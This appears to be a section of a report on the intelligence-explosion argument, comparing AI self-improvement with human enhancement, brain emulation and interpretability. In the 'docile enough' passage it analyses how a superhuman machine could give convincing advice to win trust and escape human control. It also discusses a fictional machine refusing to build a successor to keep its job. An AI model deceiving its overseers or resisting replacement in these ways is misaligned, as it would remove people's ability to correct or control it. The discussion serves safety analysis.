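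AI researchers don't share Good's certainty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers assessed a related argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, which had hardly changed since 2016.

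### What counts as more intelligence

All this assumes that one machine can be more intelligent than another in some general sense, which Chollet also denied. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the theorem is trivial and that the essay had "profoundly annoyed" him. Yudkowsky's reply, in the MIRI piece, uses a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old rule due to Laplace gives the probability that the next toss is heads as

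(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about two thirds. The rule would do no better than guessing if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, but the world has regularities. The rule works for a coin of any bias, whereas someone who always says "73 per cent" is right about only one kind of coin. A person is more general still, because they can also notice that the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. So some methods are more general than others in the actual world, which is enough for Good's purposes.

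In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version of this definition gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, with more weight on simpler environments. Only an ideal agent called AIXI reaches the top of the scale, and no computer could run AIXI. Hutter says that, taken at face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

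How much this matters depends on how far people are below the top. Perfect play is easy to learn in noughts and crosses. It also exists in chess, but finding it would take so much calculation that players can keep improving for a very long time. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top of his scale, though he can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum.

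The choice of scale also matters. If a program's score I approaches 1, then 1/(1 − I) approaches infinity, so the same progress levels off on one scale and grows without limit on the other. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't refer to intelligence. It requires one ability that grows when systems use it to build their successors, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as doing science. This version is better because people can test the two abilities separately, and progress in one may not bring progress in the other.

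Hutter also asks whether thinking faster, or having more minds, counts as being more intelligent. He considers a society of minds living in a simulated world. If the computer runs the minds and their world twice as fast, the only change they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. If it speeds up one mind and leaves its surroundings alone, that mind has longer to think before it acts and will probably decide better, but it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. If the extra compute is used to add more minds, no individual becomes cleverer. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to begin by improving its algorithms on a fixed amount of compute. Hutter thinks an explosion under those conditions is implausible,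 though he gives little argument for this.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh illustrates the objection about speed with a dog, which will never beat a decent chess player however fast it thinks.

The dog shows that speed can't replace a missing ability. But the machine in Good's argument can already design machines, and speed helps a designer a great deal. A machine that did a competent engineer's thinking a million times as fast would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, though its experiments would still run at the old speed and hold it up. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast but who get no new laboratory experiments, and he guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. The number is only an illustration, but the reasoning behind it is sound. So even if faster machines are no more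 intelligent in Hutter's sense, they could still bring about the explosion in science that Good described in 1962.

### A machine not worth building, and one that refuses

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a British physicist, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

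He didn't explain the figure, and probably couldn't have. Chalmers's idea of an extendible method supplies a better reason. Human reproduction yields the same kind of brain every time, but a method that people can improve is worth paying for even if its first product is no cleverer than a person. Bowden also left out the fact that programs can be copied. Raising a person takes about twenty years, whereas a second copy of a program costs little more than the hardware to run it.

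Good had considered one reason why paying double might not buy more intelligence. In a note to the 1962 essay he wrote that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as a company or a country can be too large. That would explain why genius and madness seem to go together. He preferred the more mundane explanations that geniuses and madmen often suffer ill treatment in their youth, and that human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy. Chollet made a similar argument in 2017, writing that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asked why this had not stopped people from becoming much cleverer than chimpanzees.

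The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered, as he had for the "selfish" machine of 1962, that it could gradually improve itself, "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". This removes the fear of unemployment but doesn't show that the machine would want to change. A machine that dislikes the idea of a successor may also dislike turning into something it wouldn't recognise, and it might worry about whether its goals would survive the change. It would also have to improve its own design at some point, because new equipment alone wouldn't be enough.

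Chalmers thinks unwillingness is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. Machines might not create successors because people designed them not to, or because they see that successors are against their interests. People might also decide not to build AI+. When Chalmers raised this possibility with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. One machine that very much wants to create better ones would be enough for an explosion, but only if no other machine was already able to stop it.

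### "Docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control"

Chalmers's quotation of Good stops just before the proviso about docility. The shortened passage reads as a promise that machines will do all further inventing. The proviso makes it also a threat model, an account of what could do harm and why the obvious protections might fail. Controlling a machine and escaping control are both intellectual activities, and an ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses every human at both. The argument doesn't establish what the machine would want, but if it wanted to get round a human safeguard, it probably could.

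Good's solution is circular because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. People would need the advice to be sure the machine is safe, but they can rely on the advice only if the machine is already safe. By Good's own measure, the weight of evidence, convincing advice is a sign of docility only if a docile machine is more likely to give it than a hostile one. A docile machine would give convincing advice to help people, but a clever enough hostile machine would also do so, to make people trust it and leave it alone. The weight is then close to zero, so people learn almost nothing about whether the machine is docile from how convincing its advice is.

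People would learn more from the machine's advice if they could check it without trusting the machine, as a mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found. But this gets harder as the machine draws on knowledge that people lack. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person doesn't know that the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, and so couldn't tell that the design would cool a house until somebody built it and switched it on. Testing an ultraintelligent machine's plan for its own control by trying it out would be risky.

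The circle is easier to escape if people can begin with a machine only slightly more intelligent than they are. In Chalmers's version, the first AI+ is such a machine, and its creators have a fair chance of testing it and finding out what it values. A system that values scientific progress has a good reason to build a successor that values it too, because that would bring more progress. The successor has the same reason and is better able to get the design right. People would then have to check only the early generations. They might start with a limited system that answers questions and has no goals of its own, or with simulated or enhanced human brains, whose values would be imperfect but familiar.

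The weakness of this plan is that the chain can be long. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, and nobody repairs mistakes, the values have a 61 per cent chance of surviving the 49 generations in the earlier example. A later generation could repair mistakes, but only if it still held the values needed to recognise them. Hutter expects people to lose control eventually, because where machines compete for computing resources, those that seek such resources will spread at the expense of the rest, whatever values they all started with. Chalmers also warns that commercial and military competition may lead developers to ignore constraints on a system's values, particularly if these slow their work.

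## Human cognitive enhancement, and how long one round of it takes

Good's fallback, in case machines reached a limit, was "specially bred men and women". In his 1962 essay, he recommended an article by R. A. McConnell on breeding people of greater genius than any yet known. He added that the limit might last only until these people worked on the problem, in which case breeding them would be an indirect route to the ultraintelligent machine.

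Good's 1965 argument applies equally well to people. Improving human brains is an intellectual activity, so people far cleverer than anyone alive would be better at it. They could produce people cleverer still, and so on. This version needs the same unstated assumptions as the original, including that the gains don't shrink towards a limit. If software has an advantage, it must come from larger gains per round of improvement or from shorter rounds. A round starts with one change to the improver and ends when the improved version is ready to make the next change.

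### Drugs

Stimulants work within hours. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) stops nerve cells from reabsorbing dopamine and norepinephrine, which carry signals between the cells. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of ways to improve healthy minds, cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials) by Repantis and colleagues that found an effect of 1.4 standard deviations. A gain of that size would lift an average person above about 92 per cent of other people.

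But it would do so only on some tests. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, Repantis and colleagues found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function, the ability to plan and control one's own thinking. So the large figure probably concerns memory alone. *The impact of neuroscience on society* also reports that the drug's benefit for learning is mainly in what people can recall or recognise after a delay. Methylphenidate may also help partly by increasing motivation. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* describes research in which it made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises.

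The evidence on modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, is mixed. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a systematic review that found the drug improved attention even in rested people but helped sleep-deprived people much more. A more recent review concludes that it does not improve thinking at all. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

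A drug that helps a scientist remember more of what they read might well help them get more done, perhaps even in drug research. But taking it again the next day only repeats the effect. To improve further, the scientist has to find a better drug, and finding and testing one takes years.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection could make a larger and more permanent difference. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

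The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts intelligence and how many embryos there are to choose from. In IQ points, compared with picking one of n embryos at random, it is roughly

15 × r × mₙ / √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and intelligence. mₙ is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws from a bell curve will be: 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The √2 accounts for the scores of siblings differing less than those of strangers.

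*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis with figures from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores. This would limit the correlation (r) between a genetic predictor and those scores to about 0.57, and the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 IQ points. The best predictor available in 2016 would have yielded about 3 points. Real patients would have gained far less, because they often have few embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant. For two groups of IVF patients, the analysis estimates gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

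Scores have improved since. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) followed 10,000 white British children and found that such a score explained 12 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood. That makes r about 0.35, and the formula gives 5.7 points for the best of ten. But this assumes that the score distinguishes siblings as well as it distinguishes strangers. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review, explains why it usually doesn't, especially for cognitive traits. Parents who pass on a favourable variant may also provide a favourable home, and the score reflects both, but embryos of the same couple would grow up in the same home. One company that sells embryo tests reports a correlation of about 0.45 from pairs of siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of short intelligence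 tests. That would give about 7 points, but the company keeps the details of its score secret.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, puts the expected gain at about 6 points with ten embryos, 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred. An embryo added to a hundred others has only about one chance in a hundred of being the best, and even then it will probably be only slightly better than the runner-up.

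All these gains are predictions, because no child chosen by polygenic score is old enough to show what the method does for adult intelligence. The first was born in 2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Testing these children early wouldn't help much, because Lin and Plomin found that their score predicted hardly anything in infancy. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* adds that a score based on today's adults may be less accurate for future children if their environment changes, and that selecting for one trait may alter another.

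In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that some parents were already paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests that include screening for IQ, according to UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine. Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics may use it to choose embryos, and that companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services.

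In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years, with larger effects building up over several generations. Their conclusion still looks right more than a decade later.

They also saw a way to fit several generations of selection into one human generation. Clinics would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, select again and repeat. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations (for IQ, each is 15 points) in a fraction of the time it takes one person to grow up. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Even if biologists manage that, every cycle would select on the same score, so the score's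 errors would accumulate along with the gains. Nobody knows how well a score fitted to ordinary people would predict the intelligence of someone far outside their range.

### Gene editing and implants

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents wouldn't depend on the variants it happened to inherit. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* suggests that editing could in theory raise people's genetic predisposition to high intelligence from low or medium to high, using only variants that already occur in humans. It describes going beyond the human range as much less feasible.

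A polygenic score is a poor guide to which variants to edit, because it can predict well from a variant that is only correlated with the causal one, and editing that variant would achieve nothing. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* lists further problems as of 2017: each edit adds little, embryos tolerate only a few, and the editing tool sometimes cuts in the wrong place. Nobody has measured how such edits affect intelligence, because nobody has raised children who carry them.

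Brain-computer interfaces, electrodes that exchange signals with nerve cells, wouldn't require a new generation of people. Patients already use them to relieve Parkinson's disease, to communicate when paralysed and to control robot arms. But these devices restore lost abilities, and none has made a healthy person better at reasoning. *SRG 4*, notes for an online reading group, covers the chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that discusses such implants. Bostrom doubts they would do much for healthy people, because extra data is of little use unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improve. He also thinks copying knowledge between brains is probably infeasible, because each brain stores it in its own way across many neurons.

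A phone provides most of the advantage of storing facts in an implant, without surgery, although a person might still find a fact easier to use if they didn't have to look it up. The software in an implant can change in minutes, but the neurons around it have to adapt by learning.

### Why evolved brains are hard to improve

Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg have proposed testing any supposed enhancement by asking why, if it would be an improvement, evolution hasn't already made it. They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge". If a little more of some brain chemical made people cleverer and had no drawbacks, people whose genes supplied it would probably have left more descendants, and by now nearly everyone would have it. So a simple change that seems to bring only benefits probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

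The challenge has good answers. Conditions may have changed. A brain that used more energy could have killed its owner in a famine, but would do little harm where food is cheap. Evolution also favours traits that increase the number of descendants, and being good at mathematics may not increase it. Finally, there may be a better design that evolution could not reach through small steps that each leave a working brain.

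Good's remark about top-heavy heads describes a limit of this kind. In the same note, he says that a neuron may be as small as it can be without too much "noise" in its signals. Drugs can't change either limit. Stimulants help most when people are tired, which also fits the challenge, since restoring a brain to its usual condition is easier than improving on it.

Genetic selection avoids part of the challenge because it uses variants that already exist. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations that evolution hasn't yet removed. *SRG 4* mentions "spell-checking", which would correct them, and suggests that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. So evolution doesn't seem to have brought people near the limit of human brainpower, even if it has made further gains hard to find.

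The challenge hardly applies to a recently written scaffold, but it applies more to a model's weights because gradient descent has already made an enormous number of small improvements to them.

### A generation against a training run

One round of human enhancement by embryo selection takes roughly 26 years, because pregnancy takes nine months and a child who goes on to a doctorate will be about 25 before doing independent research. A language model can edit its scaffold and run a quick test in perhaps ten minutes, while a training run for a new model may take three months. Twenty-six years is enough time for 104 training runs one after another, or about 1.4 million scaffold edits.

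Now suppose, very generously, that each human round doubles people's ability to do research. For a series of training runs to keep up, each would have to multiply the ability of the AI by a factor g, where

g¹⁰⁴ = 2, so g ≈ 1.0067

An improvement of two thirds of one per cent per run would be enough, or about one part in two million per scaffold edit.

These figures overstate the case for software, because fast rounds can produce a large total gain only if each round improves the system. Most edits don't help, the helpful ones may run out, and a quick test won't show whether an edit has made the system better at research. In 1962 Good observed that programmers could change their programs "in minutes rather than weeks", so he expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for the next eight years or so. Programs became even easier to change, but the ultraintelligent machine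 he predicted did not arrive in 1978.

Still, a factor of a hundred is hard to make up. Iterated embryo selection would make each human round more productive but not much shorter, because the people it produced would still have to grow up and learn their subject before they could improve the method. Clinics could start a new group of children every year, but ordinary researchers would have designed the genes of every group started in the first 26 years.

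### Brains in software

Whole brain emulation would remove the long childhood. It means copying an individual brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works as the original did. Sandberg and Bostrom described the steps in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) keeps their distinction between an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, and a simulation, which may reproduce only the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it couldn't.

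To make an emulation, scientists record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then adjust the properties of the simulated neurons until their activity matches the recordings.

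An emulation of a trained scientist could start work at once, and so could a thousand copies of it. A faster computer would make it think faster. Researchers could try a change on one copy and go back to a saved version if it failed, though the copy might object. The emulation would have a human mind, with human knowledge and values, but its rounds of enhancement could be as short as any program's. The speed of enhancement therefore depends on whether a mind runs in biological tissue or software, and a human mind could in principle run in either. Running in software wouldn't make the mind easy to understand, because the file would list billions of neurons and their connections with no explanation of what any of them was for.

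Current technology is a long way from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while detecting each separate signal. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons and connections that don't come from any real person. Nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out.

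The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are also larger and more intricate than those of a fish larva, and correcting the tracing by hand is already a bottleneck in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly toward brain emulation, so more money and people might speed up the work considerably.

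### What people have in their favour

Human enhancement may be slow, but it starts with a mind that already works. People can learn a new science, notice that a question is badly posed and look after themselves for decades. A modest improvement to a good scientist yields a better scientist straight away, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI would first have to reach that level. This advantage was bigger when he and Good were writing than it is now that AI systems do some of the work of research.

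The values of enhanced people would also be more familiar than a machine's. Good needed his machine to be docile enough to explain how to control it. People haven't solved the problem of controlling one another either, but they have long experience of human ambition and have built laws and elections to restrain it. Other people would have twenty years to get to know an enhanced child as it grew up, and nobody could make ten thousand copies of it overnight. Enhancement is slow, which is a disadvantage in a race but gives people time to notice a mistake. Familiar values don't guarantee safety, since clever people have done a great deal of harm and far cleverer ones could do more.

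People can also become more capable together without any change to their brains. Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed in 1962 to "augment" human intellect with better tools, notations, methods and training. His laboratory developed the computer mouse and early systems for editing and linking documents on a screen. He wanted his team to use its own inventions to invent better ones, which he called bootstrapping. The rounds of this recursive loop are short because a programmer can start using a better editor on the day it works.

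The economist Robin Hanson discussed this example in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which the two later collected in a book. The chapter is called "Engelbart as UberTool?", after Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools until it overtakes everyone else. Engelbart's group tried something similar and did not overtake anyone, although much of the world eventually adopted its ideas.

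One reason is that the tools sped up only part of the work. A better editor saves time on writing and searching, but people still have to come up with the ideas, and their brains stayed the same. In Yudkowsky's terms, Engelbart's loop was weakly self-improving. Even so, loops of this kind, such as writing, printing, universities and computers, account for most of the difference between what people can do now and what they could do ten thousand years ago. But AI systems can use most of these aids too, so they don't give people a lasting lead over AI.

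### Enhancing people first

Some of the people most worried about superhuman AI want to make humans smarter before anyone builds it. The idea has a long history at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that, apart from brain emulation, iterated embryo selection might be the only way to raise human intelligence enough to substantially change the chance that people build "Friendly AI" (AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests) before any other human-level AI. Yudkowsky, who once hoped to build a seed AI, has in recent years called for a halt to developing superhuman AI and wants people to use the time to raise human intelligence.

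The reasoning is that controlling a superhuman AI may be too hard for people with their present abilities. The first attempt may also be the only one, because a machine that escapes control could prevent a second. Smarter people would have a better chance of solving the problem, or of recognising that they hadn't solved it.

MIRI was less sure in 2013 that enhancement would help. A much smarter humanity might be wiser, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI thought that work on making AI capable was easier to divide among many people working separately than work on making it friendly, so a large supply of talent would speed up capability more. Good's bred geniuses would have sped up capability too, since he imagined them trying to overcome the limit on machine intelligence. The plan therefore requires enhanced people to care about safety, or a ban that holds even when many more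 people are able to break it.

Embryo selection is also slow. A child from an embryo selected this year would begin research in about 2052. Some supporters of genetic enhancement concede that it will help only if AI that transforms the world does not arrive until about 2050 or later. Without a long halt in AI development, the children would probably begin work after the machines they were supposed to make safe had been built. Treating adults would avoid the wait, but the drugs have weak effects and no implant has yet improved reasoning in healthy people.

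Embryo selection also faces objections unrelated to AI. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that it may create false expectations, encourage parents to treat children as objects and stigmatise traits. He wants professional bodies and governments to warn parents and consider prohibiting the practice, possibly allowing it later for serious late-onset diseases. A child selected in the hope that they would help make AI safe would face unusually heavy expectations and might prefer other work.

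## Read-write access: what an AI can inspect and change in itself

Software can go through a round of improvement in ten minutes because somebody can open its files, change them and run the result, which nobody can do with a brain. Yudkowsky's case for self-rewriting AI rests largely on this difference in read-write access, the ability to inspect every part of a system's state and change any part of it exactly.

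### Where the argument comes from

The earliest full statement of this idea seems to be Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), where Yudkowsky lists about ten advantages that minds in general might have over human ones. One is better support for inspecting and changing their own workings. He observes that people can think about their thoughts but can't inspect their individual neurons. They can't watch themselves form a memory or see how their attention gets divided, so they can't deliberately adjust either. He adds that computer hardware suits this kind of self-inspection because it can record every step a program takes and save the program's state to a file without losing anything.

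In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished guide to designing self-enhancing AI, with a section called "The AI Advantage". Robin Hanson granted that AIs should be able to modify some aspects of their own architecture more easily than people can, but he doubted that this would lead to a long run of easy, large improvements. He wrote that people also keep finding easier ways to change themselves and their societies, yet they grow mainly by accumulating many small gains. The day after the announcement, Yudkowsky replied that evolution had improved people from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. That difference is real, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's doubt about how many good changes there are to find, because easier access doesn't increase their number.

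Yudkowsky returned to the comparison with biology in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), where he called the human brain "not end-user-modifiable". It did not evolve for people to alter, and a small change in its chemistry can bring on schizophrenia. He compared upgrading a scanned brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and argued that building the aircraft would be easier. He did not claim to be highly confident that building a safe AI would be easier than enhancing people.

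Yudkowsky's 2002 paper also gives a warning that matters a good deal for current systems: a real AI would not necessarily inherit the advantages of ordinary programs, which never get bored or lose their place in a long calculation. He wrote that a real AI is no more a computer program than a person is a cell. It would think at a much higher level than its code, so being able to see the code might not be enough.

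### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Anyone with access to an AI's files can read its whole state.
2. They can change any part of that state exactly and leave the rest alone.
3. They can copy the state, try a change on the copy, and keep the original if the change fails.
4. The AI itself can do all of this.
5. People can do none of it with a brain.
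6. So an AI can improve itself faster and more reliably than people can enhance their brains.

The fifth premise needs a small qualification, since everyone changes their own brain by learning. But this learning happens within a fixed design. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in February 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished this kind of learning from changing source code.

The conclusion also requires a way of finding changes that help, which the list leaves out. Sotala (2012) says in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind that modifies itself has to understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. He thought that engineers could deliberately build an AI that was easy to understand, and that it might even read its own design documents. An emulated brain would have a harder time understanding itself because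 it has no design documents.

On long jobs, the bug-fixing agent from the start of this report sometimes loses track of which files it has already changed. It identifies a possible cause in the part of its scaffold that shortens its notes when they get too long. It could proceed as follows.

- Copy: it duplicates the scaffold's folder, which takes less than a second.
- Edit: in the copy, it rewrites a few lines so that the list of changed files survives every shortening.
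- Test: the old and new versions each try to fix 100 bugs that the company's programmers have already solved.
- Compare: the old version fixes 60 and the new one 66.
- Keep or revert: the agent adopts the new version or deletes it.

Most of this takes few resources. The comparison takes more, because six extra bugs out of a hundred could easily be luck. If the results vary independently, the standard error of the difference (its typical size when there is no real difference) is about 6.8 percentage points. With 2,000 bugs it falls to about 1.5, so a gain of six points would be convincing. A surgeon trying to improve a patient's memory would face the same statistical problem, but couldn't operate on a copy of the patient or restore the old brain afterwards.

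### Advantages that come from access, and those that don't

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital minds, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Three of them follow directly from read-write access. Software is easier to edit than a brain, so an experimenter could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain and see what happened. Software is also easier to duplicate, and each duplicate starts with everything the original knew, unlike a baby. Copies can also share memories by exchanging files. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise every hour, so that each knows what the others have learned.

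When companies train a neural network, copies of it already do something close to exchanging knowledge directly. The copies process different text at the same time, pool the corrections each computes, and apply the same change to their weights. This works because the copies have identical layouts. Bostrom pointed out that minds that store knowledge in different formats couldn't simply swap it.

Read-write access also contributes to two more of the advantages Sotala lists, though it isn't enough by itself. Identical copies may cooperate better than people because they start with the same goals. An AI could also acquire new mental modules, though somebody would first have to design them. Yudkowsky was interested in a module that would give an AI a sense for code. He compared human programmers to blind painters who also lack the part of the brain that handles vision. A program with the right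 module might recognize at once that two pieces of code do the same job, much as people see that a blue cup is still blue in yellow light. Sotala's example is two programs for the Fibonacci numbers, one that repeats a loop and one that calls itself.

The other five advantages are about hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A nerve carries signals at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain must be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre for a signal to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. Computers can also have more working parts, more memory and more reliable components. A machine could have all these advantages even if nobody could inspect or change it, and an AI on a slow computer could still edit itself.

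Hall estimates what a human-level AI could do through speed alone, without improving itself. By his reading of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast ten years later on hardware that cost the same. It could take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. These figures are reasonable, since at human speed the course would take 167 hours and the lifetime's output 38 years. But Hall also says the AI could read an average book in one second, which implies that a person reads one in 17 minutes. If a person takes eight hours, the AI would need about half a minute.

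The factor of 1,000 assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every 18 months, as Yudkowsky assumed in 2002, ten years bring a factor of only about 100. More processors don't always make a single mind faster, either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from n processors when a fraction f of the work can go on in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

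If 95 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 1,000 processors make it about 20 times as fast, and adding more processors, however many, would barely speed it up further.

Hall kept speed separate from the question of whether a mind can improve itself without limit. The two reinforce each other, since a fast AI with access to itself can try more changes in a week. But the distinction helps when comparing AI with human enhancement, because speed is a reason to expect any digital mind to get more done, even if it never changes its own code.

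Sotala also gives an example of how much changing a program can improve its performance on the same hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a favourable case, and human programmers improved the algorithms.

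### Reading the weights

For ordinary source code, the argument holds up well. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no AI could work out by itself what two versions of a stack have in common. (A stack is a collection of data from which a program always takes the newest item, and programmers can store one in several ways.) Language models now routinely explain what such versions have in common, and can replace one with the other.

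A running language model takes text as input, and its weights act on that text without being part of it, much as neurons act on a person's thoughts without appearing among them. To inspect its weights, a model would need permission to open the file that stores them and tools to analyse it, because reading the numbers one by one is impractical. Suppose the file holds 100 billion weights and each takes up four tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. A model that can take in a million tokens at a time would have to fill its input 400,000 times to read the file, and would still have to work out what the numbers do.

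Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter on global risk, explains why complete access to a system may not tell anyone what it does. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program performs even a simple task such as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. He also warns that people might create AI by combining algorithms that work, without deeply understanding how the whole system works. Training a neural network is a fairly good example of this, because gradient descent selects weights that lower the loss, whether or not anyone can understand them.

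Interpretability researchers try to recover that understanding afterwards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

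When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. They tested this by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They had identified a step in the model's reasoning and could change it predictably. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse.

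Researchers have also tried Sotala's suggestion of designing an AI to be understandable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a program with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate the few parts of the model that performed the task. They estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. A developer racing against competitors is unlikely to use that much more compute to make a model easier to understand, though the amount needed may fall. AI systems that do the analysis themselves may also make ordinary networks easier to understand.

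### Whether a model can report its own states

A model might not need to read its weights if it could detect what was happening inside it, as people notice that they are distracted. A model's description of its own thinking is poor evidence that it can do this, because it has been trained on many human descriptions of thinking. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, so it had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

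A better test puts something into the network that the text doesn't mention. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the model's internal activity for a word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the result to its activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report detecting something and then name the right concept.

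The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the pattern at the most favourable depth and strength. It never claimed to have found a pattern in 100 runs without an injection, so its successes were not lucky guesses. Stronger injections didn't help, because they confused the model. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and later models may well do better, but noticing a planted concept is far easier than finding a flaw in one's own reasoning.

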